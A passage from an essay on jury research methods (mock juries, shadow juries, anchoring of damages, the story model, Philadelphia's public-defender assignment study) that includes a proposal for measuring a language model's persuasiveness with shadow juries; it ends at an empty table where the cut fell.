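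| Method | What researchers can observe | What they cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of real jurors after a verdict | Which general statements real jurors endorse | What anyone said in the jury room, or beliefs that jurors hide |
| Interviews with real jurors, where lawful | What jurors remember of a real deliberation | What they forgot or prefer not to report |
| Mock jury with deliberation | Every word of the discussion, and the effect of changing one feature of the trial | How people talk when the verdict counts |
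| Conviction statistics | What real juries decided | Why they decided it |

Read this way, both sets of findings can be right. Ellison and Munro, who ran two of the English studies, found mock jurors who rejected rape myths on a questionnaire and then relied on those myths during deliberation. A person may sincerely disagree that victims always fight back and still wonder why this particular woman has no scratches. *Myths about Myths* (2022), a commentary by a larger group of researchers that included Chalmers, accuses Thomas of confusing abstract beliefs with applied ones. I think this criticism is right. Thomas showed that few jurors openly endorse the crudest myths, but a questionnaire can't support her broader conclusion about bias.

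The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, reported a "lack of consensus" in the research in *Evidence in sexual offences prosecutions* (2025). It proceeded on the basis that there is a risk of myths influencing jurors, but recommended keeping juries in sexual offence trials because it found too little evidence to justify removing them. Lewis (2026) repeated the Commission's reading of the research in *Evidence to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee* while Parliament was considering the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which would change the tests for admitting the kinds of evidence most likely to bring myths into a trial.

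### Ross's proposal

Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks researchers could resolve much of this by recording the deliberations of shadow juries at real trials. Researchers would get a full record of the discussion, as in a mock-jury experiment, without needing scripts or actors. They could also run small experiments within a trial, such as giving guidance about rape myths to one panel but not another, or recording each juror's opinion before and after the discussion.

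The plan answers Thomas's objection to volunteers, because courts summon more people than they need and researchers could recruit from those sent home. A complainant might not want a dozen extra strangers in the room, and Ross would accept her refusal, since the research doesn't need every trial. A trial takes days, so participants would cost more than in a one-hour study. It would also be awkward if a panel unanimously acquitted someone whom the real jury had convicted. Ross doubts that English law would treat this as grounds for overturning the conviction, and argues that if it did reveal an injustice, that would hardly count against the research.

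Only one or two panels can watch each trial, so researchers would learn about rape trials in general but very little about any particular one. The participants would also still know that their verdict has no effect. Ross concedes this and would treat the results as one kind of evidence among several. Researchers could make the design better suited to the dispute by giving the same participants Thomas's questionnaire before they deliberate. If people disagreed with a myth on the questionnaire but then relied on it in discussion, her survey would offer no reassurance about what happens in jury rooms.

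### Juries compared with judges

Kalven and Zeisel asked American judges presiding over jury trials what verdict they would have given if they had been deciding alone. Across 3,576 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed about 78 per cent of the time, with both favouring conviction in 64 per cent of trials and acquittal in 14 per cent. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 per cent of trials and less lenient in 3 per cent. These figures count each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. Counting hung juries as disagreements lowers the agreement rate to about 75 per cent. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study in four American courts and reported in 2005 that the agreement rate had barely changed in almost 50 years.

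Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Judges in the study would have convicted in 83 per cent of trials and juries in 67 per cent. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed in

0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33 = 0.61

or 61 per cent of trials. So the evidence that both heard accounts for the rise from 61 to 78. The same caution applies to any claim that a mock jury "matched" the real verdict in most cases. Where nearly everyone is convicted, a consultant who always predicts a conviction will have a good record.

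The judges' answers may also overstate how often judges and juries agree. *The American Jury at Twenty-Five Years* points out that the judges knew they were in a study and may have tried to anticipate the jury's decision.

Even perfect agreement between judge and jury would not show that juries are accurate. Both hear the same witnesses, and both may believe a witness who lies well. Disagreement does not show which of them is wrong, either. A jury that acquits where the judge would convict may have misunderstood the evidence, or may have taken "beyond reasonable doubt" more seriously. To measure accuracy, a researcher would need to know what really happened, and trials are usually held because that is in dispute. Kalven and Zeisel said they wanted to describe juries rather than grade them.

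John Baldwin and Michael McConville tried to judge whether real juries' verdicts were right by asking judges, solicitors, police officers and some defendants about roughly 700 trials in Birmingham and London. They classed 36 per cent of the Birmingham acquittals as questionable and 6 per cent of the convictions as doubtful, and said that the results had shaken their confidence in juries. Hastie (1981), in *Judgment Non Obstantibus Datis*, strongly criticised the study. Baldwin and McConville had not been allowed to ask directly whether a verdict was right, so they inferred this from checklists of possible explanations, using rules they never described. In London they asked only police officers. Hastie doubted that anyone could establish an adequate test of whether verdicts are correct.

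### Predicting a verdict and comparing two arguments

Northgate, the courier company, may use a mock jury to predict whether it will lose to Rivera, the cyclist. Its lawyer may instead use one to find out which of two closing arguments works better, which is an easier question to answer.

Mock jurors can be used to predict a verdict only if the share of them who find for Rivera matches the share of real jurors who would. Any bias from the sample, the shortened evidence or the lack of consequences therefore carries over into the forecast. The rehearsal must also include everything that the trial will. Even if the estimate is perfect, the verdict still depends on which jurors are selected. If 60 per cent of all possible juries would find for Rivera, the best available forecast is that she will win, and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

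A comparison of closings A and B, with mock jurors assigned to them at random, needs only

*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ = *r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ

which is true whenever mock jurors are biased by the same amount under both closings. Suppose they are 8 points too kind to Rivera. If real jurors would favour her by 50 per cent after closing A and 44 per cent after closing B, the mock jurors will show 58 and 52. Both forecasts are wrong, but the difference of 6 points is right. To learn merely which closing is better, Northgate's lawyer needs even less: the bias may differ between the two closings, as long as it doesn't differ by enough to reverse their order.

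Mock jury research still has to assume that whatever makes mock jurors unusual doesn't change how they respond to the thing being tested. Statisticians call such a change an interaction. Bornstein also looked for interactions between the type of juror and other features of the trial, and found them in only two of the 26 studies. In one, whether a robber had carried a weapon affected how experienced jurors judged an eyewitness case more than it affected students. The medium can also interact with what is being tested. In a negligence case, the number of character witnesses changed verdicts when mock jurors saw the testimony on video, but not when they watched someone read the transcript aloud. A lawyer who used the reading to test how many character witnesses to call would have wrongly concluded that the number made no difference.

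Only two of the 26 studies found an interaction, which is encouraging, but interactions are harder to detect than simple differences. With 100 people in each of four groups (students and other adults, each hearing closing argument A or B), the margin of error on the interaction is about 20 percentage points. Most of these studies could have missed an interaction large enough to mislead a lawyer.

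How realistic a mock trial should be therefore depends on its purpose. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) recommends tight experimental control for work that tests a theory, and realism for work that describes real juries or tries to change policy. Shari Diamond, a psychologist and lawyer, has suggested first testing an idea cheaply on students with a written case, then repeating the test with ordinary adults and a video. Neither stage includes real consequences, so the comparison of closing arguments is least reliable when one of them depends on the stakes. For example, Northgate's lawyer might warn jurors that a large award could put 200 drivers out of work. Mock jurors know that no driver will lose a job, so the warning may work much better in court than in rehearsal.

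## Shadow juries in real trials

A shadow jury hears real witnesses in a real dispute about drivers who could lose their jobs. This is usually the closest researchers can get to a real jury, because most courts do not let anyone watch jurors deliberate. After researchers secretly recorded juries in Kansas, the US Congress made it a crime to watch a federal jury deliberate.

### The Wichita recordings

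In the 1950s, the University of Chicago team that taped mock juries also taped real ones. They recorded deliberations in five civil cases at the federal court in Wichita to check whether jurors interviewed after a trial described the deliberations accurately, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Jury Project*. The judge and the lawyers had agreed, but nobody told the jurors. Hans Zeisel, one of the researchers, had doubts about the plan until a federal judge approved it, according to *The American Jury at Twenty-Five Years*.

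When newspapers found out, they condemned the project. A Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned the researchers over two days in October 1955 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Recording of Jury Deliberations*, 1955). The chairman, James Eastland, accused them of snooping. Members also asked Harry Kalven whether he read the *Daily Worker*, a communist newspaper, and whether he had sought clemency for Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government had executed for spying.

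A month later, Attorney General Brownell (1955) made a better argument in *Judgment by the People*, a speech to journalists. He recalled a Supreme Court case in which criminal defendants had hired detectives to follow the jurors. No juror seemed to have noticed, but the Court still upheld a finding of contempt. It reasoned that jurors who suspect they are being watched can't think calmly, and that capable people would avoid jury service. By this reasoning, a secret microphone harms later juries, because their members can't know whether someone is listening. Asking jurors for permission would answer that objection, but jurors who know about a microphone may speak differently.

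In August 1956 Congress made it a crime for outsiders to record, listen to or observe a federal jury while it deliberates or votes, even with permission. State legislatures passed bans too. In the 1970s a draft revision of the federal criminal code would have let "recognized scholars" record juries if a chief judge approved. The Senate dropped the idea, according to *The Voir Dire Examination, Juror Challenges, and Adversary Advocacy* (Bermant and Shapard, 1978), a report from the federal courts' research centre. A Senate committee thought secrecy was more important than the research, and expected trouble deciding who counted as a recognized scholar.

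A few state courts have been more willing to open jury deliberations to observers. In Wisconsin, everyone involved, including the jurors, agreed to let a television crew film a deliberation, and public television broadcast parts of it in 1986. Arizona has let researchers study live deliberations in civil cases. Shari Diamond is completing a book about a field experiment in which researchers filmed real juries, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Shari Seidman Diamond*.

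In England and Wales, section 20D of the Juries Act 1974 makes it an offence to disclose or seek information about what jurors said or how they voted during deliberation. Section 8 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 imposes a similar ban in Scotland and Northern Ireland. These rules allow more research than people often assume. In *Exposing the myth*, Thomas says she had been studying how real juries reach verdicts for a decade, in reply to a former head of the prosecution service who said on the radio that nobody could do this in Britain. She can ask jurors about their beliefs, or whether they understood the judge, but not who said what in the jury room. Ross thinks the law should also allow research on live deliberations, and calls this a moral imperative. Until it does, researchers who want to hear people discuss a real case need a second jury.

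### Thirty trials in the Oxford study

McCabe and Purves, at Oxford University's Penal Research Unit, assembled such juries for 30 various criminal trials and published the results in 1974. The Home Office, the government department then responsible for criminal justice, paid for the work, and court officials helped. According to *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, the researchers picked people from the electoral roll and seated them in the courtroom. After hearing the evidence, each shadow jury elected a foreperson, withdrew and deliberated to a verdict, while the researchers recorded the discussion for transcription. This gave them the kind of record the Chicago team had wanted, without affecting the real jury.

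*Criminal Juries*, a review of jury research, describes what may be the same study and reports that the shadow and real juries disagreed in up to a quarter of the trials. If it is the same study, that means up to seven or eight trials. With so few trials, the long-run rate of disagreement could be from about 12 to 44 per cent.

Ordinary disagreement between real juries could account for all of this. Suppose that in every trial 85 per cent of all possible juries would return one verdict and 15 per cent the other. Two real juries would then disagree with probability

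2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

or about a quarter of the time. The Oxford shadow juries could therefore have behaved exactly like real juries and still produced this result. They could also have been less reliable, if most of the cases were clear enough that real juries would almost never have split.

Seating two shadow juries at each trial, and keeping them apart, would help to separate these explanations. If the shadow juries disagree with each other in 25 per cent of trials, and each disagrees with the real jury equally often, there is no sign that knowing that the verdict counts makes a difference. If they disagree with each other in only 5 per cent of trials but with the real jury in 25 per cent, something about being a shadow juror probably affects their verdicts.

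### Three juries at each trial in Chicago

Zeisel and Diamond seated two extra juries at each of 12 criminal trials to learn how well lawyers use peremptory challenges and whether the challenges change verdicts. Three federal judges in Chicago allowed the experiment, and Zeisel and Diamond published the results in 1978. One extra jury consisted of people the lawyers had just removed by peremptory challenge. The other was a random group from the court's panel whom nobody had questioned. They called it the "English" jury because English courts usually seated jurors without challenges.

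| Jury | Who sat on it | Questioned in voir dire? | Did its verdict count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | People both sides accepted | Yes | Yes |
| Challenged | People removed by peremptory challenge | Yes | No |
| "English" | A random group from the panel | No | No |

Both extra juries had good seats, and they entered and left the courtroom with the real jury. When the trial ended, the extra jurors voted by secret ballot and then deliberated. The researchers also learned how the first ballot had split in 10 of the 12 real juries.

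To estimate the effect of the challenges, Zeisel and Diamond reconstructed the jury that would have sat without them, which was the first 12 people whom the judge had questioned and not removed for cause. If the lawyers had removed four of these people, the reconstructed jury combined the votes of those four with the votes of the eight who served. Zeisel and Diamond then converted its first votes into a probability of conviction, using the pattern that Kalven and Zeisel had found in real trials. A jury with four guilty votes out of 12 convicts about 10 per cent of the time, and a jury with eight does so about 80 per cent of the time. Kalven and Zeisel had worked out the first votes in those trials by interviewing jurors afterwards, so the conversion depended on the kind of memories that the Wichita recordings were meant to check.

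In seven of the trials, the challenges changed the estimated probability of conviction by eight points or less. In the other five, they lowered it by 13 to 72 points. One of those five defendants would probably have been acquitted anyway, since the reconstructed jury had only a 17 per cent chance of convicting. Zeisel and Diamond concluded that challenges had played a substantial part in the other four acquittals. The trial judges' opinions partly support this. In all three trials where the judge thought the acquittal had no merit, the shift was relatively large.

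Bermant and Shapard found the estimates unpersuasive, mainly because Zeisel and Diamond had to guess at missing votes. Zeisel and Diamond knew how many real jurors had voted guilty on the first ballot, but not which ones. In one trial that split six to six, only six of the real jurors belonged to the reconstructed jury, and they assumed that three of those six had voted guilty. If the six were a random draw from the twelve, that assumption would be exactly right only 43 per cent of the time. An error of one vote matters because, between four and eight guilty votes, each extra vote raises the probability of conviction by more than 17 percentage points on average.

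Some challenged people also refused to take part, including three of the six in one trial and two of the six in another. Both trials were among those with large shifts. In two other trials, the lawyers would not let the researchers learn how the first ballot split. Zeisel and Diamond assumed five for guilty and seven for not guilty, because those juries had deliberated for a long time before acquitting.

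They also scored each lawyer's challenges from −100 for the worst possible choices to +100 for the best. Prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defence lawyers +17, with wide variation, and Zeisel and Diamond judged the overall performance unimpressive. But the average score for random challenges is not necessarily zero. Bermant and Shapard worked through an example with a panel of 28 people, 22 of whom would vote guilty. A prosecutor who removed six of them at random would average −21, because each challenge would be much more likely to remove a friendly juror than a hostile one. A defence lawyer who removed ten at random would average +9. The chance score changes with the panel, so it is hard to say how much skill the Chicago averages represent.

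The study is more useful as evidence about decisions without consequences. It suggests that people don't necessarily convict more readily when nobody will go to prison. The challenged jurors' votes didn't count, but they voted guilty about as often as the real jurors did. The "English" jurors, whose votes didn't count either, were more likely to vote guilty, but they hadn't been through voir dire, in which a judge asked the other two groups about their biases and whether they could be fair. Zeisel and Diamond thought this questioning might lead people to demand stronger proof. The "English" juries also probably included some people whom a judge would have removed for cause.

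This evidence comes from only 12 trials, and lawyers had singled out the challenged jurors, so they might have voted differently from the real jurors for other reasons. Still, a researcher who wants shadow jurors to resemble real ones should have a judge question them first. A later experiment in Korea also recruited shadow jurors from people a court had called for jury service but not selected.

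*Illuminations and Shadows from Jury Simulations* (Diamond, 1997) lists six common weaknesses of mock-jury research, including poor samples and the lack of deliberation. A well-run shadow jury can avoid all of them except role-playing.

### Shadow juries for hire

Commercial shadow juries are smaller and less formal. Northgate's consultant, for example, might hire six people to follow Rivera's trial. According to *Are remote shadow juries the future of jury research?* by U.S. Legal Support, a company that sells services to law firms, shadow jurors meet the consultants before and after court each day. They also wait a lot, because they leave whenever the jury does, and lawyers often spend a third of the trial arguing points that the jury may not hear.

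The consultant asks the six what they understood and whom they believed. If four of them think Northgate's dispatcher was hiding something about the driver's hours, the lawyer still has time to call another witness or address their suspicion in the closing argument. Jennifer Scullion, a litigator, and Johanna Carrane, a trial consultant, describe this use of shadow juries in NYSBA Inside (2015), a magazine of the New York State Bar Association. They add that a consultant who sits in court and gives an opinion costs less and can also be effective.

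Sellers of shadow juries promise greater benefits. Two consultants writing in The Jury Expert, a trade journal, quote a client who called the advantage "so helpful it feels like cheatin'". They also say they have worked on several trials in which both sides had a shadow jury. *Shadow Juries and Mock Trials*, a page by the law firm Varghese Summersett, cites the Texas trial of Robert Durst, a property heir whom the jury acquitted of murder, but a single acquittal does not show that the shadow jury helped.

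Six people are enough to find many of the problems in a case. If 30 per cent of people would misunderstand the dispatcher's testimony, the chance that at least one of six does is

1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

or 88 per cent. The lawyer learns that the problem exists, though not how common it is.

The same six people are almost useless for predicting the verdict. Suppose four of them favour Rivera. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar people who would favour her runs from 22 to 96 per cent. If the true share were 22 per cent, four or more out of six would favour her about one time in 40. If it were 96 per cent, four or fewer would do so about as rarely. Suppose also that 12 real jurors vote independently and the side with the initial majority wins. Rivera's chance of starting with at least seven votes would be less than 1 per cent if the true share were 22 per cent, and more than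 99 per cent if it were 96 per cent.

To cut the margin of error to 10 points, Northgate would need nearly 100 shadow jurors, more than most courtrooms could hold. Even then, giving an opinion to a consultant every evening could make shadow jurors slower than real ones to change their minds.

### Using shadow juries to test AI persuasion

A shadow jury gives a test of AI persuasion an audience that has already spent days hearing both sides of a real dispute. Researchers could seat two shadow juries at the same trial, assign people to them at random, and interview nobody until the end. One would hear the lawyers' real closing arguments. The other would hear the same closing for the defendant, but a closing for the plaintiff that a language model wrote from the trial transcript. Only that shadow jury would hear the model's closing, so the model could not affect the real verdict. Researchers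 would compare the two juries' first votes to estimate how the model's closing compares with the lawyer's.

The real verdict would help show whether the shadow jury that heard the lawyers behaves like a real jury. If the shadow jury disagreed with the real one in half the trials, it would be risky to assume that real jurors would respond to the model as shadow jurors do.

A single trial has too few shadow jurors to measure the model's effect. With 12 people on each shadow jury, researchers would need about 33 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in first votes. The Oxford study covered 30 trials, so this is feasible, but each trial could take days and would require 24 paid participants. Researchers would also have to choose closely contested trials, just as mock-jury researchers have to write ambiguous cases.

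## How far advocacy moves verdicts

To judge whether a 10-point change in first votes would be impressive for an AI model, we need to know what human lawyers achieve with the same evidence. Trial records don't isolate a lawyer's effect, because good lawyers attract strong cases. A lawyer who wins 80 per cent of her trials may be very persuasive, or she may turn away clients who are likely to lose. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving mock jurors identical evidence and changing only how it is presented. Other researchers have looked for courts that assign lawyers to defendants by rota.

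### The story model

Evidence reaches jurors in a muddle. In Rivera's trial, an engineer might describe the damage to the van before anybody explains why the van was at the junction. Witnesses repeat one another and leave gaps, especially about what people were thinking. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors cope by turning the evidence into a story. Their "story model" has three steps:

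1. Jurors arrange the evidence into an account of what happened, in which events have causes and people act for reasons. They fill the gaps with what they know about similar events and with their sense of what a complete story contains.
2. They learn from the judge's instructions what each possible verdict requires.
3. They look for the verdict that best fits the story. If a man in the story was pinned against a wall, for example, they must decide whether he was "unable to escape", as a self-defence verdict may require. If the story doesn't meet every requirement for guilt, they should acquit.

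When jurors can build more than one story from the evidence, they usually accept the one that is most complete, consistent and plausible. If two stories are about equally good, jurors become less sure of their verdict. So a lawyer can help her client by making the client's story easier to build, even if she adds no evidence.

Pennington and Hastie first tested the idea by interviewing mock jurors. People who chose different verdicts had built different stories, although they understood the verdicts in much the same way. In a second study, participants gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test, according to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011). They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including sentences that had never been part of the evidence. But a person might choose a verdict first and then invent a story to justify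 it. To show that stories cause verdicts, the researchers had to make one story easier to build and see whether the verdicts changed.

### The same evidence in a different order

Pennington and Hastie varied the order of evidence in an experiment with 130 college students, using a real murder case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The students listened to 100 recorded sentences of evidence, 50 for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the original trial. The students then heard the judge's instructions and chose between guilty and not guilty. The experiment also appears in Pennington and Hastie's 1988 journal article.

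| Share of students choosing guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the share of guilty verdicts by 28 points when the defence's evidence was also in story order, and by 15 points when it wasn't. The share was 47 points higher when only the prosecution had story order than when only the defence did. This difference is calculated in the same way as the measure of persuadability, except that the order of the evidence changes instead of the advocates. Each group had only about 32 students, so the margin of error on the 47-point difference is about 21 points, and the true difference could be between 26 and 68.

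When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference (59 per cent against 63). A researcher who compared trials where both lawyers told clear stories with trials where neither did might conclude that storytelling has no effect.

The effect is probably smaller in a real trial. The students went straight from the evidence to the judge's instructions. In a real trial, a lawyer whose witnesses testify out of sequence can use her opening statement and closing argument to put the events in order. The students also didn't deliberate, and the case supported two plausible stories, which many cases don't.

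In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that the story model fit people who judged the case once, at the end. People who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adding up separate items. A persuasion test that repeatedly asks listeners for their opinion may therefore measure a different kind of reasoning from one that asks only at the end.

### Asking for more money

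Lawyers can influence damages simply by naming a figure. Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen or heard, even if it tells them little. Jurors are vulnerable to it because pain has no market price. *From Meaning to Money*, a study of how jurors choose awards, reports that they usually give more for serious injuries than for minor ones but have great trouble settling on a sum.

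In a 1996 experiment, Chapman and Bornstein gave mock jurors the same injury case and changed only the amount the plaintiff requested. The four requests ran from $100 to $1 billion, according to LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014). Larger requests led to larger awards, although they didn't change how badly jurors thought the plaintiff had been hurt. The size of the request also affected jurors' ratings of whether the defendant had caused the injury, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*. The experiment had only 56 mock jurors, or about 14 for each request, so it is poor evidence about the size of the effect.

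*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Compared with hearing no number, hearing one moved decisions towards it by 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The gap between people who heard a high number and people who heard a low one was 0.91 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimates to 0.40 and 0.62. If awards followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.62 would mean that a randomly chosen juror who heard the high number would award more than one who heard the low number about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no anchoring.

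Anchoring also occurs outside courts. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found a large effect that remained after correction for unpublished studies. Legal training seems to give little protection. Bystranowski and colleagues found a slightly smaller effect among legal professionals than among other people, but the difference could be due to chance. They describe experiments in which participants, including judges, chose prison terms closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the demand was random. Even a legal limit can raise awards. In an experiment by the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski, described on LexBlog, Canadian judges set damages for pain and suffering. Those reminded of a $300,000 cap awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others.

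The unit in which a lawyer states a damages request can also affect the award. McAuliff and Bornstein told 180 people that the defendant was responsible and asked them to set damages for two years of pain. Some heard a request for $175,000, and others heard nearly the same total expressed as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced larger awards than the monthly rate, which did no better than making no request.

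Real jurors may be harder to anchor. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) studied actual deliberations in Arizona. Jurors often called the plaintiff's request outrageous, and requests for pain and suffering influenced them less than requests for losses that evidence could establish more objectively. Diamond and colleagues concluded that extreme requests may not have much undue influence. Bystranowski and colleagues cite the same research as support for anchoring in real cases. The two readings are compatible, because a juror who accepts the plaintiff's figure for medical bills is influenced by the request, but invoices support that figure.

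The Arizona lawyers also chose their own requests, presumably to suit each case, so the study can't show what the same jury would have done with a different figure. Deliberation is another possible explanation for the weaker effect, since a juror who thinks a request is absurd can tell the others. The Arizona study is better evidence of how a request affects a deliberating jury, but the laboratory estimates are better for its effect on a person deciding alone.

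### Answering with a lower number

Northgate's lawyer could answer a request for $5 million by proposing $50,000. Many defence lawyers avoid this because they fear that naming any figure will sound like admitting fault. Campbell and colleagues tested the tactic in 2016 with a shortened medical malpractice trial. In different versions, the plaintiff asked for $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering, and the defence ignored the request, attacked it as outrageous, or proposed $50,000 in case the jurors decided to award anything.

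*Anchors Away* (2026), an ALFA International seminar paper for defence lawyers, reports that jurors were no more likely to find the defendant liable when the defence named its own damages figure. Doing so cut the overall award by 43 per cent compared with ignoring damages, and by 76 per cent compared with attacking the plaintiff's request. The tactic was less dependable than these percentages suggest. The defence's choice of reply made some difference against the smaller request, but none of the three replies was effective against the $5 million one. The paper also lists one earlier study in which a defence figure reduced awards and another in which it had no effect.

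The pooled results are also mixed. In studies that compared the main anchor with no number, its effect was 0.63 standard deviations when it stood alone and 0.40 when a competing number was present. In studies that compared high requests with low ones, the effect was larger with a competing number, though chance could explain the difference. Bystranowski and colleagues think competing numbers weaken the main anchor's effect somewhat but don't cancel it.

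According to LexBlog, plaintiffs' lawyers are cautious about asking for too much because greed may alienate the jury. In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, the higher request slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning, but the larger awards more than made up for it. If a higher request cut Rivera's chance of winning from 60 to 55 per cent but raised her likely award from $200,000 to $400,000, the average value of her case would rise from $120,000 to $220,000, yet a researcher who looked only at who won would count the request as a failure.

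Speaking second might also help the defence. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) cites psychological research suggesting that the order of evidence could matter in criminal cases. The order of numerical recommendations may not matter, though. When 475 German law students read sentencing recommendations from both sides, each influenced their sentence, but it made no difference which came first.

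### Philadelphia's one-in-five rule

In April 1993 Philadelphia began assigning every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. The other four got court-appointed private lawyers paid by the county. A clerk kept count in a log book, so the strength of the case did not affect the assignment. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) used this rule to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

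Some defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. A family might raise the money for a private lawyer, or the Defender Association might discover that it had once represented a witness. Only 59.2 per cent of the defendants assigned to a public defender still had one at a later hearing, and 15.5 per cent of the others had acquired one. Those who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the clerk had originally formed them and then adjusted for the switching. Of the defendants assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2 per cent received life sentences, against 19.5 per cent of those assigned to public defenders. The assignment changed the type of lawyer for 59.2 − 15.5 = 43.7 per cent of defendants, so the estimated effect of actually having a public defender is

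(26.2 − 19.5) / 0.437 = 15.3

percentage points. After Anderson and Heaton took account of defendants' ages, criminal records and charges, the estimate was 16 points, a reduction of 62 per cent. They also estimated that public defenders' clients would spend 2.6 fewer years in prison on average, a reduction of 24 per cent.

The study is often remembered for another figure, a 19 per cent reduction in murder convictions, which is much less secure. That is a drop of 11 percentage points, but the estimate without the extra adjustments is 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Anderson and Heaton note that even the 11-point estimate is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes, while the effect on life sentences remains significant. About 80 per cent of defendants in both groups were convicted of at least one charge, with no clear difference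 between the groups.

Anderson and Heaton also analysed the same cases as earlier researchers had, comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusting for known differences. With this method, public defenders seemed to make no difference to murder convictions, and their estimated effect on life sentences fell from 16 points to 5. Researchers who compare clients of lawyers who use AI with clients of those who don't will face the same problem.

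Other assignment studies, which Anderson and Heaton summarise, found smaller effects in less serious cases. Iyengar found that federal public defenders obtained sentences 16 per cent shorter than appointed lawyers did. In Clark County, Nevada, Abrams and Yoon found that each extra year of a public defender's experience shortened sentences by 1.7 per cent. The average sentence there was about seven months, so an extra year of experience shortened it by less than four days.

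### What the better lawyers did

Much of the public defenders' advantage in Philadelphia came from outside jury trials. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely than appointed lawyers' clients to plead guilty to at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders persuaded clients to admit lesser crimes to avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed lawyers' clients went to trial more often, which lost them the benefit of a deal and won few extra acquittals. Plea bargaining involves persuading the client and the prosecutor rather than a jury. A lawyer's skill in court may still matter indirectly, because predictions about verdicts influence plea bargains and civil settlements, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of jury research.

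The public defenders also had more help. Two lawyers worked on each case, with investigators and with specialists who gathered evidence about the defendant's life, and the office had its own money for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer had to ask a judge to pay for experts and received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that many hours would have earned less than $5 an hour. Anderson and Heaton conclude from interviews with judges and lawyers that appointed lawyers prepared less, and think this was the immediate cause of their clients' worse outcomes.

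Public defenders may have been better in front of juries too. Their clients pleaded guilty more often but were no more likely overall to be convicted of at least one charge, so those who went to trial must have been convicted less often. The defenders either argued better or chose better which cases to try, and the data don't show which. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. The courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of all charges and 16 of the others. The defendants in each pair faced charges over the same events but may have played different roles, such as gunman and driver.

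The 16-point reduction in life sentences is therefore the effect of an entire defence, and nobody knows how much of it came from persuading jurors. It would be the wrong comparison for an AI model that only drafts closing arguments, but a better one for a system that also searches the case file for contradictions, suggests witnesses and advises on a plea.

### Strong evidence and close cases

Lawyers can matter this much, but the strength of the evidence is usually a better guide to who will win. Judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study agreed more often than they would have by chance, presumably because both were responding to the same evidence. In Philadelphia, four in five defendants were convicted of something, whichever kind of lawyer they had. One federal judge, responding to a finding that lawyers have little effect on outcomes, told researchers that the facts produce a substantially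 correct verdict.

A weakness of this evidence is that lawyers help determine which facts the court hears. If Northgate's lawyer never finds the shopkeeper who saw Rivera riding without lights, the judge and jury will both hear a stronger case for Rivera than they should. They may agree, and the difference a better lawyer would have made won't appear in the statistics.

Even with the evidence fixed, a lawyer can have a large effect in some trials and almost none in most. Suppose that replacing an average lawyer with an excellent one doubles the odds of winning, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A client whose chance was *p* now has a chance of

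2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If an excellent lawyer doubles a client's odds of winning, the chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 per cent in an even case, from 95 to 97 per cent in a nearly certain one, and from 5 to just under 10 per cent in a nearly hopeless one. In a set of 100 trials, of which 40 are nearly hopeless, 40 nearly certain and 20 even, the lawyer adds 17 points in the even cases but only 6 points on average. The evidence makes a difference of 90 points between the best and worst cases, so it is by far the better predictor of the verdict.

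Doubling the odds is an assumption, but a modest one compared with the evidence-order experiment, where rearranging one side's sentences changed the odds of a guilty verdict by a factor of two to four. Pennington and Hastie also found that the results fitted a statistical model in which each side's order changes the odds by a fixed factor, whatever order the other side uses.

Kalven and Zeisel thought close cases are different because jurors follow the evidence when it is clear but feel free to let their sympathies decide when it is balanced. If so, a lawyer's appeal to sympathy could gain more in a close case than the formula predicts, because jurors who would normally ignore it have a reason to listen.

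A result in percentage points from an AI test is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how jurors split without the model's help. A 17-point gain on an evenly split case may reflect the same skill as a 2-point gain on a lopsided one. A fair comparison between the model and a human advocate also requires both to work on the same case, since most of the figures below come from different cases and measure different outcomes.

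| Study | Design | What varied | Effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
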